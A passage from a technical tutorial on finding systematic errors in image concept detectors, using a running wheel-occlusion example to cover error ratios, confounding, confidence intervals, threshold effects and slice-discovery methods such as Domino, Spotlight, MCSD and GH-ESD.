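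A cause can also push the two rates in opposite directions. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five object detectors, which are networks that find and name objects in photographs. When they shrank one object per photograph and filled in the space it left, misses per image rose by 106% on average, while false positives fell by 18%. The detectors were mostly reporting fewer objects, and a combined error count would have hidden part of that change.

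### The error ratio

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images that show a wheel. The wheel is partly hidden in 200 of them, and the detector misses 60 of those. It is fully visible in the other 800, and the detector misses 40. The false negative rate is therefore 30% for partly hidden wheels, 5% for fully visible ones and 10% overall.

The error ratio divides the rate in a group by the overall rate, so for occlusion it is 30% / 10% = 3.0. There is a second way to get the same number. Let N be the number of images, E the number of errors, n the number of images in the group and e the number of errors in the group. Then

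(e / n) / (E / N) = (e × N) / (n × E) = (e / E) / (n / N)

The left side is the group's error rate divided by the overall error rate, and the right side is the group's share of the errors divided by its share of the data. Occluded wheels make up 60% of the errors and 20% of the images, which again gives 60% / 20% = 3.0. The right side is useful when someone has sorted errors by hand and knows roughly how common each property is in the data.

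A ratio of 1 means the group's error rate equals the average. The average includes the group itself, which makes the error ratio smaller than a direct comparison between occluded and clear wheels (30% / 5% = 6). The ratio is also limited by the overall error rate, because no group can have an error rate above 100%. If the detector misses half of all wheels, for example, no error ratio can exceed 2. The ratio is therefore better for comparing groups within one detector than for comparing detectors with very different overall error rates.

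### When size explains part of the gap

Occluded wheels have a false negative rate 25 percentage points above that of clear wheels. But distant cars have more things in front of them, so occluded wheels also tend to be small. The same 1,000 images look like this when split by size:

| | Small wheels | Large wheels | All wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occluded | 54 of 150 missed (36%) | 6 of 50 missed (12%) | 60 of 200 missed (30%) |
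| Clear | 26 of 100 missed (26%) | 14 of 700 missed (2%) | 40 of 800 missed (5%) |
| Gap | 10 points | 10 points | 25 points |

Among wheels of similar size, occlusion adds 10 points. The other 15 points of the gap between occluded and clear wheels come from size. Being small adds 24 points whether a wheel is occluded or clear, and 75% of the occluded wheels are small, compared with 12.5% of the clear ones. Those shares differ by 62.5 percentage points, and 62.5% of 24 points is 15 points. This is called confounding, which occurs when a second property that affects the errors is unevenly spread over the groups being compared.

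Someone who saw only the raw gap might spend weeks collecting photographs of hedges, when a network that takes larger images would probably help more. Occlusion adds 10 points to the miss rate for both small and large wheels, but it multiplies the rate by 1.4 for small wheels and by 6 for large ones. Both comparisons are correct, so it is best to report all four miss rates, for small and large wheels with and without occlusion.

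Real data show the same effect. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, tested image classifiers on objects cropped from videos. On the full test set, their best model was right on 89.4% of unoccluded objects and 59.7% of those more than half hidden, a drop of about 30 points. On a subset without small or blurred images, used to compare models with people, the same model's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 77.2%, a drop of about 17 points. The subset also had equal numbers of images from each class, which may explain some of the difference.

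Even after splitting by size, the remaining gap may not be due to occlusion. The occluded wheels in the "small" column may be smaller than the clear ones there, in which case finer size bands would shrink the gap further. Pose and background may also differ, but splitting a thousand images by every factor at once leaves too few in each group. If a gap remains after the splits, that is a good reason to edit images and test the cause directly.

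### How far to trust a small group

The figure of 12% for large occluded wheels rests on six misses. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with such a count. For an observed rate p in n images, its ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For 6 of 50, this gives about 6% to 24%. The more familiar interval, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down for rare errors. If a detector misses 0 of 20 wheels, the familiar formula gives a range from 0% to 0%, while Wilson's gives 0% to 16%.

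The overall rate of 10% lies inside the range from 6% to 24%, so these 50 images can't show that large occluded wheels are missed more often than average. They do appear to be missed more often than large clear wheels, for which 14 misses in 700 give a range of about 1% to 3%. The gap between 36% and 26% among small wheels is uncertain, because with 150 and 100 images its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 21 points. Combining the two sizes gives a gap of 10 points with a range of about 2 to 18, so occlusion probably matters, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

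Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many images. With 24 misses in 200 images, the rate is still 12%, and the range is about 8% to 17%. The formula also assumes that the images are independent, so fifty frames from one video of one car provide much less information than images of fifty different cars.

### Many comparisons and a held-out check

Small groups are more likely to mislead when there are many of them. If a detector misses 10% of wheels whatever the circumstances, a group of 10 images has a 7% chance of containing three or more misses, which is an error ratio of at least 3. Among 40 such groups, about three will reach that ratio by chance. For a group of 50 images, the chance of a ratio that high is below one in 10,000.

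The simplest precaution is to list a few suspected causes before looking at the errors. If many comparisons are necessary, a common correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a 5% rate becomes 0.25% for each. This strict threshold can hide real weaknesses in small groups.

The worst group in any search tends to look worse than it is, because chance errors helped put it at the top. A held-out check avoids this problem. Before the analysis, the images are split at random into two halves. The analyst looks for groups with high error rates in the first half and measures only those groups in the second. Suppose the first half shows 9 misses among 25 wheels behind fences at night, or 36%. If the second half shows 3 among 24, most of the first result was luck. Images of the same car should go into the same half. Kassaw and colleagues took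 a similar precaution by splitting their training and test data by whole videos rather than single frames.

### What ImageNet-X found in 2022

The best-known study of this kind is *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022). Annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with three typical images of the same class, which were those that ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. They ticked whichever of sixteen factors made the image different, including pose, background, size, texture, "object blocking" (another object is in front) and "partial view" (the frame cuts the object off). They also described the difference in a few words.

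Annotators ticked pose for about 80% of the images, so grouping images by pose is nearly useless. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues therefore kept one main factor per image, the ticked factor closest in meaning to the written description. They then used the annotations to study 2,200 models.

The models had much the same weaknesses, whatever their design or training method. Accuracy was below average when another object blocked the view, and for unusual textures and subcategories. Partial views did little harm, probably in part because networks commonly train on random crops, which cut objects off as the edge of a picture does. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with stronger cropping, partial views became rarer among its errors. Occlusion by another object and truncation by the frame therefore belong in separate columns, even though both hide part of an object.

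The evidence on blocking is limited, despite the number of models tested. Object blocking was the main factor in only 80 of the 50,000 images, and a single annotator judged each image. For a model with 84% accuracy, an error ratio of 2 on those 80 images means about 26 errors, and the Wilson interval for the ratio is about 1.5 to 2.7. Adding models doesn't narrow this range, because they are all tested on the same 80 images. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also found that ImageNet's own labels are less accurate for the factors associated with more model errors, so some of the apparent errors may be label errors.

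### Recognition under occlusion since then

Newer image classifiers recognise partly hidden objects almost as well as people do. Kassaw and colleagues compared models with human volunteers on 552 images from 23 classes, with 184 images at each level of occlusion. Their best model was Swin, a transformer network, and they also included VGG-16, an older design.

| Share of the object hidden | People | Swin | VGG-16 |
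|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 94.0% | 75.5% |
| Up to half | 86.2% | 83.7% | 67.4% |
| More than half | 80.0% | 77.2% | 55.4% |

Each row has 184 images, so a 3-point difference between people and Swin could easily be due to chance. Swin reached this accuracy even though Kassaw and colleagues had fine-tuned it only on unoccluded objects.

The table also includes a human baseline, which an error ratio alone lacks. For objects more than half hidden, the error ratio is 1.5 for both Swin and people. Much of each object can't be seen, so a ratio above 1 is not by itself evidence of a fixable fault. VGG-16 has a lower ratio, 1.3, because it also does badly on clear images, but it makes about twice as many errors as Swin on the mostly hidden objects.

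Accuracy depends on the kind of occluder as well as how much of the object it hides. In the same study, Swin nearly matched people when solid grey boxes hid large parts of an object, but fell well behind when thin lines or grids hid the same area. Kassaw and colleagues suspect that small occluders spoil the patches into which a transformer divides its input. A loose hedge resembles a grid more than a box, so the kind of occluder should be recorded in its own column. *OASIC* (2026) reports that textured occluders lowered accuracy far more than plain grey ones in a task with closely related classes, and that no single model was best at every level of occlusion.

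Severe occlusion remains hard for current image classifiers. *PRISM* (2026) tested models on ImageNet images with 60% or 80% of the patches hidden, one large block covered, or only a single square visible. Every model lost accuracy in every test.

Other recent work tests whether models can work out what is behind the occluder. *CAPTURe* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) put a black box over part of a regular pattern of objects, such as rows of cups, and had models give the total number. The average error of four vision-language models rose from 21% to 27% when the box was added, while people had an error of about 4% with the box in place. Liu and colleagues had models choose the complete appearance of a partly hidden object from four options. Average accuracy fell from 57% when less than a fifth of the object was hidden to 37% when two fifths or more was. Newer models have since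 replaced all those tested, so the gaps between models and people are probably out of date.

The two kinds of task correspond to the two labelling rules. Naming an object from what is in view has become much easier since 2022, while describing the hidden part was still a clear weakness in 2025. But none of these benchmarks tests detectors for parts. A classifier can recognise a car from its roof and windows, whereas a wheel detector must rely on whatever part of the wheel is visible.

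### Searching combinations of attributes

Sometimes errors come from a combination of attributes, such as small wheels seen from the front. Nine yes-or-no attributes give 18 groups defined by a single attribute (yes and no for each) and 144 defined by two (36 pairs × 4 yes-or-no combinations). A program can score the detector on all 162 groups.

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, use an existing algorithm called SliceLine for this. In their simplified version it works as follows:

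1. Make a table with one row per image or object, a column for each attribute and a final column with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer.
2. Form every group defined by a single attribute, such as "occluded". Discard groups below a minimum size, by default 1% of the data.
3. Score each remaining group and keep a list of the highest scores.
4. Form every combination of two attributes, apply the same size limit, score the groups and update the list.
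5. Continue with three or more attributes if wanted, and stop at a chosen depth. Gannamaneni and colleagues stopped at two.

The score rewards a high error rate and penalises a small group:

score = α × (group error rate − overall error rate) / overall error rate − (1 − α) × (N − n) / n

The first fraction is the error ratio minus 1. The weight α is 0.95 by default. For occluded wheels, the score is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 4 = 1.70. The other groups in the wheel example come out like this:

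| Group | Images | Error ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occluded and small | 150 | 3.6 | 2.19 |
| Small | 250 | 3.2 | 1.94 |
| Occluded | 200 | 3.0 | 1.70 |
| Clear and small | 100 | 2.6 | 1.07 |
| Occluded and large | 50 | 1.2 | −0.76 |

The search ranks small occluded wheels first, which is useful for finding where errors are common. But it compares every group with the overall average, so it ranks large occluded wheels near the bottom, even though the detector misses them six times as often as large clear ones. Measuring how much an attribute adds to the error rate still requires comparing groups that differ only in that attribute.

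Object size can also mask the effects of other causes. Gannamaneni and colleagues removed pedestrians that took up few pixels before searching for weaknesses in pedestrian detectors, partly because size would have dominated the results. Among the remaining pedestrians, the worst group for one driving dataset was "occluded and not blurry", with an estimated error rate of 22%, compared with about 6% overall.

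The "not blurry" labels seem unreliable. They came from CLIP, an image-text model, while the occlusion labels came from the dataset's annotations. In a manual check of 60 samples per label, an estimated 48% of the pedestrians CLIP labeled "not blurry" were sharp.

Wrong attribute labels usually make a weakness look milder, because they mix the groups. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this with

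true rate = [r₁ × q₀ − r₀ × (1 − q₁)] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Here r₁ is the error rate among images that the labelling tool puts in the group, and r₀ is the rate among the others. q₁ is the share of the tool's "yes" labels that are right, and q₀ is the same for its "no" labels. Suppose a tool marks wheels as occluded with q₁ = 0.7 and q₀ = 0.95, and the true miss rates are 30% for occluded wheels and 5% for the rest. The observed rates would be 22.5% and 6.25%. The formula gives (0.225 × 0.95 − 0.0625 × 0.3) / 0.65 = 0.30, the true rate for occluded wheels.

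The correction assumes that the tool's mistakes are independent of the detector's. That is doubtful for occlusion, since both may fail on the same unclear images, and Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the assumption does not always hold. The result also becomes unstable when the denominator is near zero. The denominator was about 0.2 for the blur labels, so changing a few verdicts in the manual check could have changed the estimate a lot.

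The correction helped where the labels were better. On a collection of celebrity portraits, an image classifier did not output "person" for 69% of the women wearing hats, according to human labels. With CLIP's labels, the apparent rate was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%.

The held-out check matters more for this kind of search than for any other method here, because about 8 of 162 groups would appear significant at the 5% level by chance even if the detector had no weaknesses.

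### How the threshold changes the pattern

All the counts so far depend on the threshold score above which the detector counts a concept as present. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured the effect of this threshold for single neurons. They gave a concept label to each of the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a network trained to recognise scenes, then counted how often a neuron responded to web images that did not show its concept. They did this at four thresholds, each set as a share of the neuron's highest recorded activation.

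The neuron labelled "buffet" was active on 83.6% of buffet images. It was also active on many others:

| Threshold | Unrelated web images | Unrelated images from ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| Any activation | 32.7% | 40.1% |
| Above 20% of the maximum | 12.4% | 25.8% |
| Above 40% | 3.7% | 9.5% |
| Above 60% | 0.8% | 1.8% |

The neuron looks like a poor detector at the loosest threshold, where it responds to a third of all inputs, but it almost never gives a false alarm at the strictest. Dalal and colleagues' main table gives the hit rate only for the loosest threshold, so it doesn't show how many buffets the neuron misses at stricter ones.

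The second column comes from ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes, and its rates are higher at every threshold. An error rate measured on one set of images may therefore be too optimistic for another. For most of the concepts in Dalal and colleagues' main comparison, however, the rates were higher on web images. They tested for this difference in 33 concepts or combinations at four thresholds, and 72 of the 132 tests passed at the 5% level. Chance alone would account for about 7. Individual passes need checking, because "central reservation" (the strip between two carriageways) is listed as a pass at the 60% threshold even though its rate was 2.9% on web images and 3.8% on ADE20K.

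Requiring several neurons to be active at once has a similar effect to a stricter threshold. One "skyscraper" neuron was active on 99.4% of skyscrapers and 54.9% of unrelated web images. When Dalal and colleagues required four neurons to be active together, the figures fell to 80.6% and 13.1%.

A threshold can also change which suspect looks guilty, because scores fall by different amounts in different groups. Suppose the wheel detector gives these results on the same 200 occluded and 800 clear wheels:

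| Threshold | Occluded wheels missed | Clear wheels missed | Gap | Error ratio for occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 30 (15%) | 8 (1%) | 14 points | 3.9 |
| 0 | 60 (30%) | 40 (5%) | 25 points | 3.0 |
| 1 | 120 (60%) | 200 (25%) | 35 points | 1.9 |

As the threshold rises, the gap widens and the error ratio falls, so someone could use the same scores to argue that a stricter threshold makes occlusion a bigger problem or a smaller one. It is therefore best to fix the threshold before looking at the groups, normally at the value the detector will have in use, and to repeat the count at one looser and one stricter setting. If the detector does worse on occluded wheels at all three settings, the pattern does not depend on the particular threshold chosen.

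## Grouping errors when the cause is not suspected

Counting errors by occlusion or size only works for causes that somebody thought to record. If the wheel detector also fails on wheels caked in snow, and the table has no column for snow, those misses stay spread over the existing groups. Slice discovery methods search for groups of images with many errors without needing a list of suspected causes. A program first turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar images get similar lists. It then searches for regions among the embeddings where the detector is often wrong. A person looks at the images from each region and tries to identify what they have in common.

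Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* describes a search for errors in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The search returned two groups of photographs in which the classifier had trouble recognising cars: those taken from inside a car and those of racing cars. A self-driving car company could ignore the errors on photographs taken from inside a car, but a sports broadcaster would need the classifier to recognise racing cars.

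The search needs images that the network did not train on. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* that a network often fits its training images almost perfectly. Its few mistakes on those images therefore reveal little about new ones.

### Two requirements that pull apart

According to *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a useful group must have a high error rate and be coherent, meaning that its images share a property people can recognise.

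It is easy to find a group of inputs with high error, or a group that shares a recognisable feature, but harder to find one that meets both requirements. Every prediction has a loss, a number that is largest for confident mistakes, so one could take the 50 images with the highest loss. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) reports that, for a network that classified faces by gender, such images were a mix of covered faces, poor lighting, blur and faces partly out of the frame. For a network that rated product reviews, the reviews with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled. Red cars, by contrast, are a recognisable group, but a wheel detector probably does no worse on them than on other cars.

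The requirements conflict because a real property almost never produces an error every time. Suppose the detector misses 20 of 50 wheels behind hedges. The full group has a clear name and an error rate of 40%. Dropping the 30 correct answers raises the rate to 100%, but the group no longer shows how often the detector misses wheels behind hedges. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A search that returns only the other 10% would make it seem that the classifier always fails on such photographs. After naming a group, one therefore has to collect all the images with that property, including those the search left out, and measure the error rate again.

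### Domino, step by step

Domino needs three things for each image: the image itself, its true label and the model's prediction.

1. An image-text model, such as CLIP for ordinary photographs, turns each image into an embedding. If the embedding is long, Domino compresses it to 128 numbers.
2. A mixture model sorts the images into 25 overlapping groups. Each group has a centre and a spread in the embedding space, a rate for each true label and a rate for each prediction.
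3. Domino keeps the groups in which the predictions differ most from the labels.
4. It retrieves a phrase to describe each group.

The second step chooses the groups that make the data most probable. For one image, the quantity to maximise is

Σ over groups of P(group) × P(embedding | group) × P(true label | group)^γ × P(prediction | group)^γ

and the program maximises the product of this sum over all images. The exponent γ sets how much a shared type of error counts compared with visual similarity. At γ = 0, this is ordinary clustering by appearance.

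Suppose two groups are the same size, and 95% of the images in each have the label "wheel". Group A contains mostly cars behind hedges, and the detector outputs yes for 10% of them. Group B contains cars in the open, and the detector outputs yes for 95%. A new photograph has the label "wheel", the detector outputs no, and the embedding fits B 100 times better than A. The label is equally likely in both groups, but a "no" is 18 times as likely in A as in B (90% against 5%). At γ = 1, the photograph goes in B, because 100 is greater than 18. At γ = 10, the factor of 18 becomes 18¹⁰, about 3.6 trillion, so the photograph goes in A.

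Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10, which is less extreme than it seems in this example. Each image's embedding has 128 numbers, so it can fit one group better than another by an enormous factor, and without a large γ a single yes or no would hardly affect the grouping. They advise lowering γ when the groups look incoherent and raising it when the model does well on them.

For the third step, Domino adds up the differences between each answer's share of the labels and its share of the predictions. In group A, "yes" makes up 95% of the labels and 10% of the predictions, a difference of 0.85. The difference for "no" is the same, so the total is 1.7. In group B, the total is 0. This measure misses errors that cancel out. If half of a group were missed wheels and half were false alarms, labels and predictions would both be 50% "yes", and the total would be 0 although every answer was wrong.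 To make such mixtures less likely, Domino starts each group with images that are almost all of one kind, such as missed wheels.

The last step relies on CLIP giving texts and images comparable embeddings. Domino averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. For cars in snow, this should remove most of "car" and leave something close to "snow". Domino then compares the result with thousands of candidate phrases and returns the best match. For one set of photographs, the candidates were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia. Such a list contains "hedge" but not "half-covered wheel", because each candidate adds only one word.

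To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases in which they knew a classifier did badly on a certain group. They planted these groups by making a subclass rare in the training data, tying the label to another attribute, or mislabeling part of a subclass. Domino found 36% of the planted groups, and no earlier method found more than 23%. On ordinary photographs, the first phrase Domino returned was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on how they planted the group.

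Where the label was tied to another attribute, sorting the images into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections found the planted groups better than Domino's mixture model did. A classifier that has learned the other attribute mostly fails where that attribute and the label disagree, so the misses and false alarms are already close to the planted groups. For anyone who suspects a proxy, looking through separate lists of misses and false alarms is therefore a good first step before installing a grouping tool.

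### Searching the network's own activations

Two earlier methods take the embedding from the last hidden layer of the network under study. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, which splits the images of each class into clusters and measures the error rate in each. In one test, a network that had to recognise blond hair did badly on blond men, who made up 6% of the blond faces. GEORGE put about 88% of these men into one cluster, but they were only about 14% of the images in it. Someone looking at a sample from that cluster would see mostly women and would probably not guess that the network did badly on blond men.

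Spotlight, the method of d'Eon and colleagues, searches for one region at a time. It moves and resizes a sphere in the embedding space to maximize the average loss inside it, giving the most weight to images near the centre. The sphere must hold a minimum share of the data (2% for images). Spotlight then reduces the losses of the images it has found and searches again.

On the network that classified faces, Spotlight's first region contained faces in profile, and its third contained some faces that were in shadow or partly covered. Each of GEORGE's clusters for the same network mixed camera angles, lighting and covered faces. So the last layer can place partly hidden inputs close enough together for a search to find them, although the evidence is a handful of regions that d'Eon and colleagues judged by eye. Because Spotlight uses only the loss, it can't distinguish a miss from a false alarm.

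### Manifold compactness

Yu and colleagues' method, MCSD, directly optimises the coherence of a group. It links every image to its 10 nearest neighbours in the embedding space. A group's compactness is the average number of links from one of its images to others in the group, so it ranges from 0 to 10. Following links through neighbouring images is meant to capture similarity better than straight-line distances across the whole space.

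MCSD then chooses a limited number of images to maximise

total loss of the chosen images + λ × number of links among them

The limit is 5% of the data for sets of fewer than 5,000 images and 1% for larger ones. Suppose the limit is four images. Four unrelated mistakes with a loss of 2 each score 8. Four hedge photographs that are all neighbours of each other have 12 links, because each links to the other three. If their losses are 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.3, they score 4.8 + 12λ. At λ = 0.2 that is 7.2, so the unrelated mistakes score higher. At λ = 1 it is 16.8, so the hedge photographs score higher, even though the detector was right about one of them.

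The blond-hair task shows the same trade-off in real data. The network was right on 76.4% of all blond faces, and on the following shares of the groups that MCSD returned:

| λ | Accuracy in the group | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 2.94 |
| 0.8 | 18.1% | 3.71 |
| 1.5 | 30.1% | 7.14 |
| 2.0 | 33.8% | 8.09 |
| 3.0 | 45.1% | 7.99 |

Between λ = 0.8 and λ = 2, compactness more than doubles and accuracy rises by 16 points, so the group becomes easier to recognise but contains fewer errors. The random sample that Yu and colleagues show from the group at λ = 2 contains only men. Surprisingly, the first row doesn't have the lowest accuracy, even though it ignores coherence. This is probably because Yu and colleagues chose the group on one set of images and measured it on another, and a scattered collection of mistakes doesn't carry over to new images.

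MCSD needs only a loss for each image, so it also works on networks that locate objects. Yu and colleagues applied it to a pedestrian detector on a driving dataset, and all the images they show from the group it returned were taken at night.

### How much the methods recover

Plumb and colleagues tested several methods on networks with one to three planted groups each, first using drawings of simple shapes and then photographs. Their method, PlaneSpot, compresses the network's activations to two dimensions, adds the network's confidence and clusters the result. Yu and colleagues used 886 of the Domino cases and reported a different measure, the number of a method's ten highest-ranked images that belonged to the planted group.

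| Method | Planted groups found, drawings | Planted groups found, photographs | Share of top ten images that belong (tied attribute / rare / wrong labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% | 32% / 29% / 43% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% | 36% / 53% / 52% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% | 26% / 18% / 29% |
| MCSD | not tested | not tested | 47% / 61% / 61% |

All the methods in the second column found far fewer groups in photographs than in drawings, although Plumb and colleagues used a looser criterion for photographs. For drawings, a method had to return groups that each consisted of at least 80% planted images and together covered at least 80% of the planted group. For photographs, both thresholds were 50%.

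PlaneSpot ranked first in its inventors' tests and last in those of Yu and colleagues. This may be because Yu and colleagues ran the methods on CLIP embeddings, while PlaneSpot was designed for the network's own activations. The rankings depend heavily on the set-up, and each paper's own method came first.

The methods found a smaller share of the planted groups when a network had more of them, and they often merged several groups into one. Plumb and colleagues examined ten of PlaneSpot's worst cases on its two-dimensional map, and in eight a person could easily tell the planted groups apart. Inspecting a plot of the embedding is therefore worthwhile, especially for a detector that may fail on hedges, snow and distance all at once. Finding no groups is weak evidence that a detector has no systematic errors, since even the best method in these tests missed about half of the groups planted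 in photographs.

### Testing hypotheses about single objects

An embedding of a whole photograph may barely reflect a detail as small as one covered wheel. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids embeddings and uses language models to propose the groups. One language model lists conditions that might make a task hard, such as "bicycle at night". A vision-language model, which accepts images and text, also describes objects in a sample of the data, and the language model turns recurring features of these descriptions into further hypotheses.

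The vision-language model then receives one object at a time, marked by a box or a point, and answers whether the hypothesis is true of it. The program reads the model's internal scores for the words "yes" and "no" and converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

match = e^(yes score) / (e^(yes score) + e^(no score))

If a hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as objects match it more closely. GH-ESD sorts the objects with a match above 0.5, slides a window along the list and fits a straight line to the errors in each window. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. Taking the steepest of many slopes favours windows where errors rise by chance, particularly small windows. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which did about equally well and seems the safer choice.

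GH-ESD comes with a benchmark, GESD, which uses over 12,000 photographs. Three researchers examined the errors of four object detectors and defined 21 recurring failures. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these and to another 21 failures for a segmentation model. For the object detectors, GH-ESD produced 102 accepted hypotheses, 74% of which matched one of the 21 failures. Together they covered 90% of the failures, or about 19. The best competing method, which combines simple tags, covered 71% with 3,666 groups, 36% of which matched a failure. A language model judged these matches and only required the two descriptions to be related in meaning, so the figures are generous. When each method picked the ten objects that best matched a failure, 73% of GH-ESD's picks belonged to that failure, compared with 63% of the competitor's. GH-ESD did better on misses (79%) than on false alarms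 (64%).

The benchmark is also tidier than a real detector's output, because Zhang and colleagues replaced every prediction outside the defined failures with the correct answer. This removed other errors that might have misled a search. Most of the success came from the language model's general knowledge. The list it wrote without the data reached 62%, while the hypotheses drawn from the data reached 21% on their own. GH-ESD is therefore closer to having a machine write and check a long list of suspected causes than to searching without any.

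For partly hidden objects, examining one object at a time helped. With the hypothesis "faces partially hidden by objects", eight of the ten best matches were right when the model examined each face separately, compared with six when it examined whole images. But the data contained too few examples to confirm or reject the hypothesis "cars occluded severely by trees". The method also relies on a vision-language model to recognise occlusion, and the models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2025 were weak at this.

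### Running the search on one concept detector

These methods were built for classifiers, but they need only small changes to work with a concept detector. The class label becomes "concept present" or "concept absent" under the chosen labelling rule, and the prediction becomes the detector's yes or no at its working threshold. Undecidable images should be removed first, since they would otherwise form a coherent group of apparent errors.

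Spotlight and MCSD need a loss instead of a yes or no. If the detector is a probe trained by logistic regression, its score s gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer. The car behind the hedge had a score of −0.9, which gives a probability of 0.29 for "wheel" and a loss of 1.24 if the label is right. The car on open tarmac, with a score of 1.5, has a loss of 0.20.

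Misses and false alarms need separate counts and separate searches, because a combined run could group wheels behind hedges with empty roads. Yu and colleagues also searched each class separately in their case studies. In the run for misses, all the labels are the same, so Domino's label term has no effect and the grouping depends only on appearance and the detector's output.

With 1,000 images of wheels, MCSD's size limit of 5% allows 50 images. If only 20 of the wheels are snowy, other images will fill the remaining 30 places, and a person may not notice the snow. Repeating the search with a limit of 2%, or 20 images, takes little time, since MCSD needed 39 seconds for about 3,000 images.

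The held-out check is needed here too, so half of the data should stay out of the search.

### When the embedding ignores occlusion

Methods that use embeddings can find a pattern only if the embedding places the affected images near each other. This is a serious problem for partly hidden concepts, because many networks learn to give an object the same embedding whether or not something covers it.

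*Contrastive* training, a common way to learn embeddings without labels, often teaches a network to give similar embeddings to two random crops of the same photograph. One crop may show the front half of a car and the other the rear half, so the network learns to disregard which parts are in view. *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2020) found that networks trained this way were even less sensitive to occlusion than networks trained with labels. This helps with recognising cars, but makes it harder to use the embeddings to find images where the wheels are covered.

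In the earlier example of 1,000 wheels, the detector missed 60 of the 200 partly hidden ones and 40 of the 800 clear ones. Suppose the embedding groups cars by colour and model, regardless of occlusion. A typical cluster of 50 cars then has 10 partly hidden wheels, 3 of them missed, and 40 clear wheels, 2 of them missed. Its error rate is 5 in 50, or 10%, the same as the overall rate. The other clusters have similar error rates, so none stands out, even though partly hidden wheels are six times as likely to be missed as clear ones.

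A method that also uses the detector's errors does not solve this. At a high γ, Domino would still gather missed wheels, but it would have to group them by appearance. It might put missed wheels on red cars in one group and missed wheels on vans in another. A person could easily blame the colour, and would discover the mistake only by measuring the error rate on all red cars.

A small sample with occlusion labels is enough to check in advance whether an embedding groups wheels by occlusion. For each partly hidden wheel, one counts how many of its 10 nearest neighbours are also partly hidden. If 20% of the sample is partly hidden, an embedding that doesn't group by occlusion gives about 2 out of 10, and one that does gives clearly more. The neighbours should come from wheels of similar size, so that grouping by distance from the camera isn't mistaken for grouping by occlusion.

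### Choosing the embedding

Sohoni and colleagues argue for using the network's own activations to group errors. If two groups had the same distribution of activations, the model would have to perform equally well on both, so a group with more misses must differ from the others at least partly in the layer that the detector reads. But clustering can overlook this difference, because it may lie only along the detector's own weights, which is one direction among thousands. Clustering may also combine errors that have different causes. If hedges, darkness and distance all remove the signs of a wheel from the activations, the resulting errors may end up in a single group that nobody can name.

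The network's own activations worked comparatively well for grouping errors when Eyuboglu and colleagues had tied the label to another attribute. A network that relies on such an attribute has to represent it, so its activations are the natural choice when a proxy is suspected.

Across all the natural-image cases with trained classifiers, the top ten images found using CLIP embeddings were right almost 15 percentage points more often than those found using the classifier's own activations. BiT, a general image network that uses no text, did as well as CLIP. But on drawings of simple shapes, Plumb and colleagues raised the share of planted groups that Domino found from 64% to 80% by replacing CLIP with the network's own activations. In the blond-hair task, BiT raised the share of blond men in GEORGE's best cluster from about 14% to 93%, but Sohoni and colleagues got better results with the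 network's own activations on the other three datasets.

CLIP can be used to describe a group of errors in words. But captions rarely mention that a hedge hides a wheel, and in the bird and monument photographs, CLIP scores for a part were almost the same whether or not the part was present. Ordinary CLIP is also poorly suited to x-rays, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained embeddings on scans and radiologists' reports. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) extends the idea by using reports and metadata along with the images.

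Cropping the image to the car or the wheel makes the covered part a much larger share of what the embedding represents. It also removes the road and other surroundings, which might be the proxy, so it makes sense to try both a tight and a loose crop. Each crop needs a bounding box. If the wheel is mostly hidden, an annotator has to estimate where it would be or box the car instead. A false alarm has no wheel to box, but if the detector produces a heat map, the region with the highest score can be used instead.

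Some methods group images by what the model computes about them. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) groups images by how the training examples influenced the model's predictions on them, which could help when the suspected source is a narrow training sample. For concept bottleneck models, *CB-SLICE* (2026) groups images using the predicted concepts.

For a wheel detector with no known weakness, a reasonable start is to embed loose crops of the cars with both CLIP and the layer the detector reads, then run the neighbour check on each set of embeddings. If both sets fail, no clustering method is likely to find the hidden wheels, and time is better spent recording occlusion by hand.

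## Describing a group of errors and checking the description

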